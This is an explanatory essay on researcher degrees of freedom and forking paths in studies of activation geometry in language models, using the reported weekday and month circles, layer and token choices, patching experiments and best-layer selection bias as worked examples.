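# Researcher degrees of freedom in neural network geometry analyses

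## What are researcher degrees of freedom, and where do they enter a claim about shape?

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, and researchers often report that these numbers form shapes. In the standard example, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models represent the days of the week on a circle. By 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, was calling the evidence for such curved structure "abundant and undeniable" in its essay *The World Inside Neural Networks*. Each of these claims depends on choices in the analysis that neither the data nor a theory fixes, and that the researcher could reasonably have made differently. These choices are called researcher degrees of freedom. They matter because researchers can make them after seeing the data, and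 someone who expects a circle may keep trying different choices until one appears.

### From a sentence to a circle

Suppose a language model is given a prompt that ends "Two days from Monday is". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that many of these analyses use, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through 32 layers, each of which reads the vector at every token position and adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. If each of those last five words is one token, they alone give 160 activations. A researcher testing whether "weekdays lie on a circle" has to choose which of them to use, because the claim doesn't specify. The token "Monday" is a natural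 place to look, and so is the final "is", where the model has to produce its answer.

Each activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Nobody can look at such a space directly, so the analyst usually runs a principal component analysis. This finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting the points along two of these directions, called principal components, gives a flat picture. Most analysts also average the activations over all prompts that share a day, which gives seven centroids, one for each day.

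Fitting a shape means measuring how closely the points match the positions the shape would assign them. Engels and colleagues number the days and give day α the target (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), which spaces the seven targets evenly around a circle of radius one. If Monday is day 0, its target is (1, 0), and Tuesday's is about (0.62, 0.78). They then find the linear map, called a circular probe, that minimizes the sum of squared distances between the mapped activations and their targets.

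Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, instead fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven centroids. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Spokes, not a Ring* that a closed curve can go through any seven points, and that only interpolation determines its path between them. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, use distances. Monday and Sunday are the two days farthest apart on a line, but on a circle of radius one they are neighbours, 0.87 apart, while Monday and Thursday are 1.95 apart. For each candidate shape, the method looks for a linear map that reproduces the shape's distances. It then selects the shape with the smallest remaining error.

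Tiblias and colleagues measure that error on points held out from the fitting. In-sample error, measured on the same points used to fit the map, would make the map look more accurate than it is.

### How far four small choices move the error rate

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" in *False-Positive Psychology* to explain why psychology published so many false findings. Psychologists mostly judged a result by its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counted as significant, so a test of a non-existent effect should give a false positive 5% of the time.

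Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 studies for each of several scenarios, drawing every observation at random so that no real effect existed. Their baseline was a comparison of two groups of 20. They then gave an imaginary researcher one freedom at a time:

- Measuring two related outcomes, and testing either one or their average, raised the false-positive rate to 9.5%.
- Testing after 20 observations per group, and adding 10 more per group if nothing showed up, raised it to 7.7%.
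- Controlling for gender, or testing whether gender changed the effect, raised it to 11.7%.
- Running three conditions and reporting any two of them, or all three, raised it to 12.6%.

A researcher with all four freedoms got a false positive 60.7% of the time. Tightening the threshold to 0.01 still left 21.5%.

Running several tests makes a false positive more likely than running one, but the increase is smaller when the tests are similar. Three independent tests at the 5% level would give a false-positive rate of 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, while the two related outcomes and their average gave only 9.5%. Neighbouring layers of a network hold nearly the same residual stream, so counting 32 layers as 32 separate tests likewise overstates the risk.

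Simmons and colleagues also showed this with real people. They reported that University of Pennsylvania students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than students who listened to an instrumental piece (p = 0.040). Every number was accurate, but the short version of the report left out a third song, a series of other questions, and the fact that they checked the results after roughly every ten participants. It mentioned that the analysis controlled for the age of each student's father, but not that the p-value was 0.33 without this control.

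None of this requires bad faith. Simmons and colleagues blamed ambiguity combined with the wish for a result. In roughly 30 articles on reaction times, they found that researchers had excluded "too fast" responses using cutoffs of 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, among other rules, all of which are easy to defend. In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that researchers, themselves included, had thought of dropping inconvenient measures as akin to jaywalking. After the simulations, they saw it as "wrong the way it is wrong to rob a bank".

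### Why a single test can still mislead

An analyst of weekday activations might answer that all this concerns people who try many analyses, and that they ran only one. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, wrote their paper for that analyst. Write y for the data, φ for the full set of analysis choices and T for the test. Several quite different procedures then end in a reported p-value:

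- **Preregistration.** The researcher fixes φ before seeing y, and computes T(y; φ).
- **Fishing.** The researcher computes T(y; φ) for many values of φ and reports the best one.
- **Open multiple testing.** The researcher computes the same many tests but reports all of them, so that a reader can allow for their number.
- **Forking paths.** The researcher computes one test, T(y; φ(y)), but different data would have led to a different φ.

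Gelman and Loken think that forking paths are the usual case, and that researchers mistake the criticism for an accusation of fishing. One of their examples is a study by Beall and Tracy, which found that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken accept this. But a pattern in red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the theory, and the study defined peak fertility differently from a very similar study published that year in the same journal.

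This spoils a single test because a p-value describes how often a procedure would give a result at least as extreme if the study were repeated many times with no real effect. If the analyst would have run different tests in some of those repetitions, the procedure includes those tests too, even if no one ever ran them.

For example, an analyst studying how a model represents weekdays plots the first two principal components at layer 20 and sees a smear. The first component often tracks something unrelated to the day, so the analyst plots the second and third, sees a ring, and tests it. If the first plot had shown a ring, the analyst would have tested that one instead. Each step is reasonable, and the analyst computes only one p-value.

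Suppose an analyst looks at two independent plots that contain only noise and tests whichever looks more like a ring. If the analyst always picks the plot with the smaller p-value, that p-value falls below 0.05 with probability 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. With 32 independent plots, the probability is 81%. Real layers are far from independent, so the probability for a sweep over layers is lower, but running only one test after looking at 32 plots does not by itself keep it at 5%.

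Choices made while preparing the data are also researcher degrees of freedom. In geometry analyses, these include which prompts to write, which to discard because the model answered wrongly, and how to average. When a reader proposed treating such choices as a separate category, Gelman (2018) replied in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* that he saw little difference, since both kinds of choice create forking paths. In *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication*, he explains that he prefers the term "forking paths" to "p-hacking" because it is descriptive rather than accusatory.

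### Counting the paths

Five choices come up in nearly every analysis of activation geometry. The options below all come from published studies, though not all of those studies are about how models represent weekdays.

| Choice | Typical options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Any layer of a 32-layer model; published choices include 2, 19 and 28 | 32 |
| Token position | The token that names the value; the last token of the prompt; the token of the generated answer | 3 |
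| Components | First two; second and third; first five; first 64; enough for 90% of the variance; no reduction | 6 |
| Candidate shapes | Line; logarithmic line; semicircle; logarithmic semicircle; circle; discrete circle; unordered clusters | 7 |
| Inputs | Calendar arithmetic; short sentences about a day; sentences that add a clock time; ordinary web text | 4 |

The three token positions and the seven shapes in the table come from Tiblias and colleagues. Engels and colleagues used the first three options for components at different points in one paper. Wurgaft and colleagues kept 64 components, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes an analysis at layer 19 that kept enough components to explain 90% of the variance. Gupta and colleagues fitted their curve without any reduction. The inputs in the table also come from their work, except for the arithmetic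 prompts.

An analysis path is one complete set of choices, from inputs to reported statistic. Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 32 × 3 × 6 × 7 × 4 = 16,128 paths, but some are impossible because not every input has three distinct token positions. "On Monday, she missed her train" has no answer token because there is nothing to answer. Gupta and colleagues' web excerpts end on the weekday, so the day token is also the last token. Calendar arithmetic allows three positions, the two kinds of short sentence allow two each, and web text allows one. That makes eight pairs of input and position instead of twelve, which leaves 10,752 paths.

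Most of these are arguably unreasonable for weekdays, since nobody expects the days to lie on a logarithmic line. But even a strict list of five layers, two positions, three treatments of the components, two shapes and two kinds of input gives 120 paths. The table also omits some choices, such as which prompts to average together. Wurgaft and colleagues average over prompts with the same correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" share a centroid, whereas Gupta and colleagues average over prompts that name the same day. Both teams studied weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, but one fitted its curve at layer 28 and the other ran its main experiments at layer 2, each for a sensible reason.

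A large number of possible analysis paths is not evidence that any particular finding is false. If nearly all of them lead to a circle, the choice among them hardly matters. To find out, researchers have to run them all and report every result, which is called multiverse analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applies this method to a different kind of claim about networks.

### What is different about networks

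Collecting psychology data costs money, and the students in Simmons and colleagues' experiments had to turn up in person. Recording an activation takes one pass of some text through the model. Once it is saved, an analyst can try other components or another shape with almost no extra effort. Tiblias and colleagues fitted more than sixty thousand shapes for one paper. They did so openly and with significance tests, but an analyst who reports a single picture could have tried just as many.

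An analyst of artificial networks can also measure every unit at once for any stimulus, whereas neuroscientists get sparse, noisy recordings from brains, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. The limits of a neuroscientist's equipment therefore settle many choices that a network analyst has to make. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found responses to social scenes in a dead fish, gives an example of what full access can produce. It fed 300 film-review sentences to an untrained language model with random weights, then correlated every principal component at every layer with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05, but they were weak, and an ordinary correction for the number of correlations tested should leave none of them significant.

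Full access helps careful analysts just as much. Shuffling the labels reuses saved activations, and several other checks described in the same paper need at most one forward pass. Analysts can also scramble a network's weights and rerun the study, a control that psychologists don't have for human participants.

Gelman and Loken allow that forking paths would do little harm where real effects are large, measurement errors small and samples big. Measurement error is small in neural networks. The same prompt yields the same activation every time, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) observes that the noise neuroscientists struggle with does not exist in this setting. The problem is sample size, because a claim about how the days of the week are arranged has only seven data points, one for each day. Engels and colleagues' weekday task has 49 prompts, and a larger study may have thousands, but additional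 prompts only locate each day's centroid more precisely.

Seven points are very few for judging a shape. In six or more dimensions, if the points are in general position, a linear map plus a constant can send them exactly onto any seven targets. An in-sample fit is then perfect whether the target is a circle, a line, or a circle with the days in scrambled order. Calendar order is harder to get by chance in a flat picture. Ignoring rotation and reflection, seven labels can go around a circle in 6!/2 = 360 orders, so if the day names were assigned to the points at random, one picture in 360 would show calendar order.

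An analyst who plots components one and two, and then two and three, at all 32 layers for the eight pairs of input and position produces 512 plots. Each has a 1 in 360 chance of showing calendar order by luck, so the expected number that do is about 1.4. That number does not depend on how similar the plots are, but a chance ordering at layer 12 is likely to persist at layers 13 and 14, because each layer only adds to what the residual stream already holds. A ring that survives across adjacent layers is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. A ring in the same order in a separately trained model is much stronger evidence, provided that the analyst did not repeat the search to find it.

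## How many choices stand behind the circle of weekdays?

The weekday circle is a good worked example because its discoverers published so many of their choices. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024; since retitled) includes plots for every layer, a list of the calendar questions the models got wrong, and a second ranking that is less favorable to the authors than the first. By a rough count, the paper depends on at least two dozen settings that someone else could reasonably have chosen differently, and it reports results under another choice for about a third of them.

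They draw three conclusions: models place the weekdays on a circle, models use that circle for calendar arithmetic, and points between two days on the circle represent times between them. Other teams have since re-examined the work and confirmed the first conclusion, narrowed the second and cast serious doubt on the third.

### Finding the circle

Engels and colleagues set out to learn whether language models have features that need more than one dimension, not to study weekdays in particular. They searched with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation as a sum of a few of them. Training penalizes both the error in the rebuilt activation and the number of directions in use.

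Two directions are enough to span a circle's plane, but both would have to be active for nearly every point on the circle. The second penalty is lower when many directions fan out around the circle and only some of them are active at any point. Neighbouring directions then point almost the same way, so grouping directions by the angle between them should put a circle's directions in one cluster. For each cluster, the authors rebuilt the activations from that cluster's directions alone, ran a principal component analysis and looked at the resulting plots.

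They did this for GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and for Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral:

| | GPT-2 small | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 7 | 8 |
| Directions in the dictionary | About 25,000 | 65,536 |
| Grouping method | Spectral clustering, with the number of clusters set in advance | Link each direction to its two nearest neighbours, then cut links with a cosine similarity below 0.5 |
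| Clusters | 1,000 | About 2,700 |
| Clusters inspected by eye | About 500 | About 2,000 |
| Circles found | Days, months, years of the 20th century | Days, months |
| Other grouping settings shown | None | Both settings varied |

The number of clusters is the least justified setting here. In a test on artificial data with two circles, the authors set the algorithm to make two clusters, and it recovered both circles almost exactly. Nobody knows the right number for GPT-2. Using far fewer than 1,000 clusters might have merged the weekdays with other words, and using far more might have split them up.

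The Mistral search is better protected because the authors varied the settings and checked whether the weekday cluster still appeared. The number of neighbours made almost no difference. A very low similarity threshold grouped all the directions together and a very high one left each direction on its own, but the weekday cluster appeared across a fairly wide range in between, so finding it did not depend on setting the threshold to exactly 0.5.

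Another choice is which components to plot. The published GPT-2 plots use whichever components show the circle best, usually the second and third. Engels and colleagues are open about having selected them after looking. Their reason is that the first component tracks intensity, which appears in the plots as distance from the circle's centre. The full cloud is therefore closer to a cone, and the second and third components give the view along its axis. An appendix plots the first four components for all three clusters, so readers can also see the views that show the circle less clearly.

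An analyst who plots four components two at a time can choose the best of six views. Each view has a 1 in 360 chance, as before, of showing the days in calendar order by luck, so the expected number that do is 1/60. Twelve months can go around a circle in 11!/2 orders, or about 20 million, so the expected number of views that show them in order by luck is about one in 3.3 million. Picking the best view is a poor explanation for the weekday circle and can't plausibly explain the month circle. Inspecting 500 clusters doesn't change this much, since only a cluster that responds to the names of days can show them in order.

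The authors would also have welcomed other shapes, and with 500 clusters and no fixed idea of what to look for, something was likely to look interesting. But after looking through about 2,000 clusters in Mistral, they reported only the days and the months, and said they saw nothing else that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. Researchers inclined to see circles everywhere would have reported more.

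### Scoring the clusters afterwards

Engels and colleagues picked out the three circular GPT-2 clusters by eye before they scored all 1,000 clusters. They wrote on a conference slide, "Our manually identified clusters score highly!"

The scoring uses two numbers to test whether a flat cloud of points is really two simpler features. The separability index measures how much information one coordinate carries about the other, after the points are rotated to make that amount as small as possible. A value near zero suggests two independent features, such as latitude and longitude. The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits inside a narrow band around one straight line. A high share suggests features that never occur together. A genuine two-dimensional feature should therefore have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

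Engels and colleagues averaged each index over four planes (components one and two, two and three, and so on), then multiplied the separability index by one minus the mixture index. On this score the day, month and year clusters rank 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. As an alternative, described in a footnote, they ranked the clusters on each index separately and gave each cluster the better of its two ranks. The ranks are then 8th, 105th and 12th.

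The days and years rank well under either formula, but the months' rank depends on which one is used. The footnote helps explain why. At most two clusters can share the same best place, so a cluster that ranks 105th must lie outside the top 50 on both indices. The months score fairly well on both indices but are outstanding on neither, so they rank higher when the two are multiplied than when only the better one counts. It is a little odd that the month circle has the unstable score, since its calendar order is by far the harder to get by luck, but the indices take no account of order or of what the points mean.

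Three clusters drawn at random would all rank in the top 105 only about once in 890 draws, so even the less favourable ranking is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is weak confirmation, because Engels and colleagues had chosen these clusters for looking like rings, and ring-like shapes tend to score well on the indices. Eight clusters also outrank the weekdays on the main score, and the team says it is unsure whether it is failing to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters. Researchers can use the scores to choose which clusters to inspect, but they still need to inspect them.

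Several smaller settings have no published alternative, including the width of the band and the 40-by-40 grid used for the information estimate. Averaging over four planes probably made the circles harder to detect, if it had any effect, because a circle appears fully in only one plane.

### Do the models use it?

A model might not use a circle that appears in its activations. To test whether it does, Engels and colleagues used their 49 weekday prompts, which combine seven days with seven durations, and 144 month prompts, such as "Four months from January is", which combine twelve months with twelve durations.

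Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so having a circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

These accuracies also depend on the researchers' choices. The authors compared only the scores of valid answers, so a model got credit for "Wednesday" even if it gave a higher score to some word that wasn't a weekday. According to their table of errors, Mistral failed all seven prompts that ask for "seven days from" a given day. If the durations had stopped at six, its accuracy would have been 31 out of 42, or 74%, instead of 63%. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B similar questions in different words, and it got 92% of the weekdays and 82% of the months right. Llama 3 8B had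 scored 59% and 99%, so whether weekdays or months are easier also changes with the model and the wording.

Engels and colleagues' main test was to change the day inside the model. At the token that names the day, they fitted a circular probe to the first five principal components. They took a prompt about, say, Monday, moved its activation to the probe's position for Thursday, and replaced everything outside the probe's plane with the average over all prompts. Then they ran the rest of the model and subtracted the score of the new answer from the score of the original one. A negative difference means the answer for Thursday now scores higher. Changing each of the 49 weekday prompts to each of the six other days gives 294 experiments, and the months give 1,584. They used all the prompts, including those the models had answered wrongly.

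They ran this at every layer of both larger models, so the analyst didn't have to choose a layer. In the early layers, moving the activation around the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the end of the prompt.

Engels and colleagues also report that transplanting the circle usually worked better than transplanting all five components. That comparison is less clean, because the five-component version left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other traces of Monday, while the circle version erased those traces. The erasure may partly explain why the circle did better. They erased the traces because models often hold backup copies of the same information, but they don't list a five-component transplant with the same erasure among their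 baselines.

The experiment shows that a single plane carries enough information about the day to control the answer. It is harder to tell whether the calendar order within that plane matters, because none of the three baselines is a probe fitted to the days in scrambled order, and a probe with five components can fit seven points on a circle fairly well by chance.

A further sweep helps somewhat. In Mistral at layer 5, the researchers tried 100 angles at each of 21 distances from the centre and recorded the top answer each time. They conclude that the model uses the angle to determine the day, though this result comes from one layer of one model.

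### A plane that predates the prompts

The best evidence against a lucky fit is an experiment by Engels and colleagues that gets less attention than the pictures. They projected the 49 calendar prompts into the weekday plane that their autoencoder had produced at layer 8 of Mistral, and the days formed a circle. The autoencoder had learned its directions from more than a billion tokens of general text, and nobody had fitted the plane to those prompts.

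They still had to fit a probe, but only from one plane to another, so it had four adjustable numbers instead of ten. Such a probe can rotate, stretch or reflect the seven points, but it can't put scrambled days into calendar order around the centre.

At layer 8, intervening with the autoencoder's plane gave an average score difference of −2.01, against −2.58 for the probe fitted directly to the prompts. The fitted probe did better at the layer where it was fitted, as expected. When both layer-8 probes were applied at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted probe gave 0.029, which is no effect in the intended direction. Some of the fitted probe's advantage must have come from details specific to layer 8. Engels and colleagues read this as "intriguing evidence" that the autoencoder finds truer, or at least more robust, features.

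The authors trained Mistral autoencoders at layers 8, 16 and 24 but had clustering results only for layer 8, so they also didn't choose layer 8 by comparing results across layers. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper how well the same experiment would have gone in the middle of the network.

The authors did choose which plots of the calendar prompts to show in the main text. It shows weekdays at layer 30 of Mistral and months at layer 5 of Llama, this time in the first two components. An appendix gives the same plot for all layers, and the authors write that the circle is visible on "many—but not all—layers". A reader who saw only the two chosen plots would think the circle more prominent than it is.

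Other teams have since found the circle with different choices. Feucht and colleagues fitted the same kind of five-component probe to Llama-3.1-8B and recovered circles across layers at the token that names the day or month. They changed the model and the prompts but did not test whether the circle depends on the number of components. Gupta and colleagues used no components. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, they computed the shortest closed tour through the seven centroids in the full residual stream, and for every curve they fitted, that tour followed the calendar. Under random labels, each such result would have a 1 in 360 chance. Multiplying these chances would overstate the evidence, because the three models learned from much the same kind of text. But the order cannot be due to a choice of projection, since the tours were computed in the full space.

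Wurgaft and colleagues found that the model's answers stayed close to the range it gives to ordinary prompts when they moved activations along a curve through the weekdays, but fell far outside that range when they moved activations in a straight line.

### The circle for the answer

The circle described so far represents the day in the question, and a circle for the day in the answer was harder to find. Engels and colleagues saw no obvious circle in the top components at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the answer. They then used regression to subtract everything that the starting day and the duration could explain separately. When they plotted what was left at layer 25 of Mistral, they saw "an incredibly clear circle".

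An analyst who sees no circle, subtracts something and then sees one is almost by definition on a forking path. The authors also used the method in a more open-ended way. They looked at what remained unexplained, added a function they thought might account for it, and looked again.

In this case, though, the subtraction can't change how the seven answer centroids lie relative to one another. Each answer occurs exactly once with every starting day and exactly once with every duration, so averaging the seven prompts that share an answer cancels out the effects of starting day and duration. The subtraction only removes scatter that was hiding the centroids, which lets the principal components turn towards them. The design is balanced because the durations run over a full week, including the "seven days from" prompts that lowered Mistral's accuracy by eleven points.

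The authors also suggested that models may compute the answer with trigonometry, much like turning the hand of a clock. The circle at layer 25 doesn't show that they do, because it could just as well be how the model stores an answer it has already computed. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds the numbers in base ten at layer 18, before a circle for the answer reliably appears.

### Early and late

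The claim about continuity is the least protected from researchers' choices. In the GPT-2 and Mistral clusters, the days sit at the corners of a heptagon with almost nothing between them. To see whether a model could fill the gaps when the text called for it, Engels and colleagues wrote phrases that put "very early" or "very late" before each day. They projected the activations from layer 30 of Mistral into the plane of the unmodified weekdays. The early version of each day lay towards the previous day, and the late version towards the next.

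They repeated this with "morning" and "evening" and got similar results, so the direction of the shift doesn't depend on one pair of words. But they show it for only one model and one layer, layer 30 of 32, which is close to the output. They also didn't test phrases unrelated to time for comparison, so a reader can't tell whether the model was placing a late Monday between Monday and Tuesday or whether almost any added words would have moved the point by a similar amount. Gupta and colleagues later reproduced the shifts but found them small, and phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size.

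## How does the choice of layer and token position change the result?

When Llama-3.1-8B answers a question such as "What day is three days after Friday?", the weekdays form a circle in its activations at the token that names the day and, many layers later, another at the end of the prompt. The model does the arithmetic in between, at a place where a search found no calendar circle. An analyst who looked only at the two circles would probably misidentify the algorithm.

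### Why a concept has no single geometry

In each transformer layer, attention copies information from earlier token positions to later ones, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Information about Friday therefore starts at the token "Friday" and in later layers also appears at the last token, mixed with information about "three". A claim about "the model's representation of Friday" is incomplete without a site, meaning a layer and a token position.

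Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, tracked the intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of independent directions in which neighbouring points spread out. This dimension rises and then falls across the layers, and both changes happen earlier for grammatical words such as prepositions than for words such as nouns. The pattern also differs between model families, so a layer that suits one kind of word in one model may be a poor choice for another kind of word or another model. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the geometry of identical tokens varies more with context in early layers than in late ones.

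Analysts also choose whether to read a single token or average over all of them. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, averaged over whole prompts so they could compare prompts of different lengths, but read single-token concepts such as "bank" at one position. This choice can affect which layer looks best. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) compared language models with brain scans of people thinking up unusual uses for objects, and the depth of the layer that matched the scans best depended on whether the analysis used the last token or the average.

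### Where Llama does the sum

Feucht and colleagues located the arithmetic by patching, which means running the model on one prompt while replacing an activation with one from another prompt. For example, they replaced the last token's layer 15 activation in "five days after Thursday" with the one from "two days after Monday". In 81% of such trials, the model combined the new duration with the original day, which in this example gives Saturday, two days after Thursday. So at layer 15 the last position already holds the duration but not yet the day. The day is added around layer 18, and from that layer on the last position holds the answer.

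Distributed alignment search was used to separate the day, the duration and the answer within one activation. The method trains a small set of directions, looking for ones where swapping only that part of the activation changes the model's output as if a single variable had changed. Just before the MLP at layer 18, swapping the day or the duration separately succeeded more than 98% of the time. Just after it, swapping the answer succeeded 98% of the time. In the month task, the success rate for swapping the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points across that same MLP, so "layer 18" can refer to two sites with very different contents.

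They then looked for circles, using the same kind of five-component probe that Engels and colleagues used. The table shows what they found at each site and what an analyst who looked only there might conclude.

| Site | Finding | Tempting conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Token naming the day, across layers | A circle of weekdays | The model rotates around the week |
| Last token, just before the layer-18 MLP | Day and duration, separately swappable | The model has not combined them yet |
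| Last token, just after the layer-18 MLP | No reliable calendar circle, but circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 | The model adds in base ten |
| Last token, from layers 22–25 | A circle for the answer | The model computed the answer on a circle |

A circle with period 10 puts 4, 14 and 24 at the same point. Feucht and colleagues found these circles by training probes for every period from 1 to 150 on plain sums such as "6+8=". The probes worked reliably for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and probes trained only on sums also produced circles when applied to months, weekdays and hours. So there are circles at layer 18, and an analyst who tests only for a period of seven will miss them.

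The most convincing evidence for ordinary addition comes from patching between tasks. When the researchers patched from "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model tended to output 14, which is six plus eight, August's number in the year. Across the month prompts, these patches produced the expected sum more than 60% of the time (counting some answers that were 100 too high, such as 114), and they never made a month more likely. Patching in the other direction, from 6+8 into a month question, gave February.

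If the model worked by rotation, sums of 9 and 21 would look the same by this point, since both mean September, but patching showed that they were still distinct. Even when the model answered a month question wrongly, patching revealed the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert a sum such as 30 into a month. The pattern of errors also fits this two-step process. The model was always right when the sum was 12 or less but only 68% right when it was between 13 and 24, whereas on a circle the step from December to January is the same as any other.

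The sums also depend on very few parts of the network. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP. Turning them off reduced accuracy from 95% to 24% on addition and from 92% to 41% on weekdays. Turning off all the other neurons in that MLP instead left accuracy at 86% on addition and 90% on weekdays.

The missing calendar circle at layer 18 is weaker evidence than the results above. The probe covers only the five largest components at the last position, and a circle could lie in smaller ones. Engels and colleagues found their answer circle in Mistral only after subtracting other effects. The case for addition would hold even if the circle were present, because it requires only that the model hold a sum that has not yet wrapped around and use it, and the patches and the neurons show both.

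### Choices inside the interventions

Interventions come with settings of their own, and some of these matter much more than others.

The number of directions is one of the harmless choices. Feucht and colleagues tried one to eight directions for weekdays and months, and up to sixteen for hours and addition, then reported the accuracy of whichever count scored highest on 512 test pairs of prompts. At 98% accuracy, the standard error on 512 pairs is about 0.6 percentage points, so picking the best of eight should add less than one point.

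The way the researchers formed the pairs is a bigger concern. The model answered about 70 of the 98 weekday prompts correctly, and those 70 can form about 4,900 pairs. The researchers drew 4,096 pairs and held back 512 of them for testing, so nearly every prompt in the test pairs must also have appeared in training, paired with a different prompt. The 98% result shows that the swap works for new combinations of familiar prompts, but not that it would work for new wording. The test of the neurons was harder because it used a reworded weekday question. Turning off the same 28 neurons cut accuracy on that question from 95% to 50%.

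They also tuned the training settings at layer 18, which they already suspected was important, and used those settings at every layer. This could make other layers look a little worse than they are. The tuning is unlikely to have created the result, because patching the whole activation requires no training and pointed to the same layer.

The steering strength is more troubling. To steer the model towards a chosen sum, the researchers moved its activation to the corresponding angle on each circle and multiplied the circle's radius by ten. They acknowledge that needing such a large factor suggests these features alone may not override what later layers do. The averages also obscure some failures, since steering worked well on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". The factor of ten weakens any claim that the circles alone control the answer. It is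 less of a problem for the claim about what the circles encode, because stronger steering doesn't by itself explain why the model gives the intended month.

Another problem with the weekday results is that nobody knows which number the model assigns to Monday. Feucht and colleagues first assumed 1, but the patched outputs formed a neat diagonal that was off by four, so they renumbered Monday as 5. For steering, they counted Saturday as 0 because that gave the most consistent results, and wrote, "We acknowledge that this is messy". If Monday is 5, the sums from 10 to 16 run from Saturday to Friday. The two numberings are therefore closer than they look, because weekday steering used only periods of 2, 5 and 10, which can't distinguish 10 from 0.

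Even so, choosing the numbering after seeing the output gives an analyst several chances at a good score, so the weekday accuracies deserve less weight than the month ones. The diagonal is safer evidence because renumbering the days can shift it up or down but can't create it.

The researchers chose by eye the cutoff that yields 28 neurons, and they think it misses some neurons that handle large sums. A different cutoff would change the count, but a tiny fraction of the MLP's neurons would still do most of the computation. These results come from one model, and the researchers don't assume that other models work the same way.

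### What happens when only the best layer counts

Feucht and colleagues chose layer 18 because patching there changed the answers, not because the geometry looked best there. In many other studies, the analyst computes a score at every layer and reports the highest. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), for example, bases its main comparisons on each model's best layer.

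A maximum is biased upwards because the layer that wins is partly the one with the luckiest error. Suppose every layer has a true score of 0.30, and measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best score will then average:

| Layers searched | Errors independent | Errors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 32 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
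| 80 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

On new data, the selected layer would average 0.30 again. The right-hand column is probably closer to real networks, because neighbouring layers are so similar. The bias also depends on whether there is a real peak. If one of the 32 layers truly scores 0.60 and the rest score 0.30, that layer is selected almost every time, and the reported score averages 0.60, with almost no inflation.

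*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* found the same contrast in real models when it compared them with brain scans. It first reported each model's score at its best layer, then chose the layer using four fifths of the human subjects and scored it on the remaining fifth. The typical score fell by 0.13, about a third of its value. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large model with a clear peak, fell only from 0.565 to 0.557. Gemma-3-270M-IT, the smallest model in the study, fell from 0.278 to 0.011, so almost all of its apparent similarity to the brain came from picking the layer that happened to score highest.

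In this study, deeper models gained less from searching across layers, even though they had more layers to try, because they tended to have real peaks in similarity. The correction therefore barely changed the correlation between model size and similarity to the brain, which went from 0.55 to 0.56.

When two networks share no signal, depth inflates their similarity score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) simulated pairs of networks whose activations were pure noise and recorded the highest similarity between any layer of one and any layer of the other. This maximum was higher for networks with 128 layers than for networks with 2. They also prove an upper bound on the inflation, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of layer pairs searched. Going from 4 pairs to 16,384 multiplies the bound by only about 2.6, because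 it grows more slowly as the search widens.

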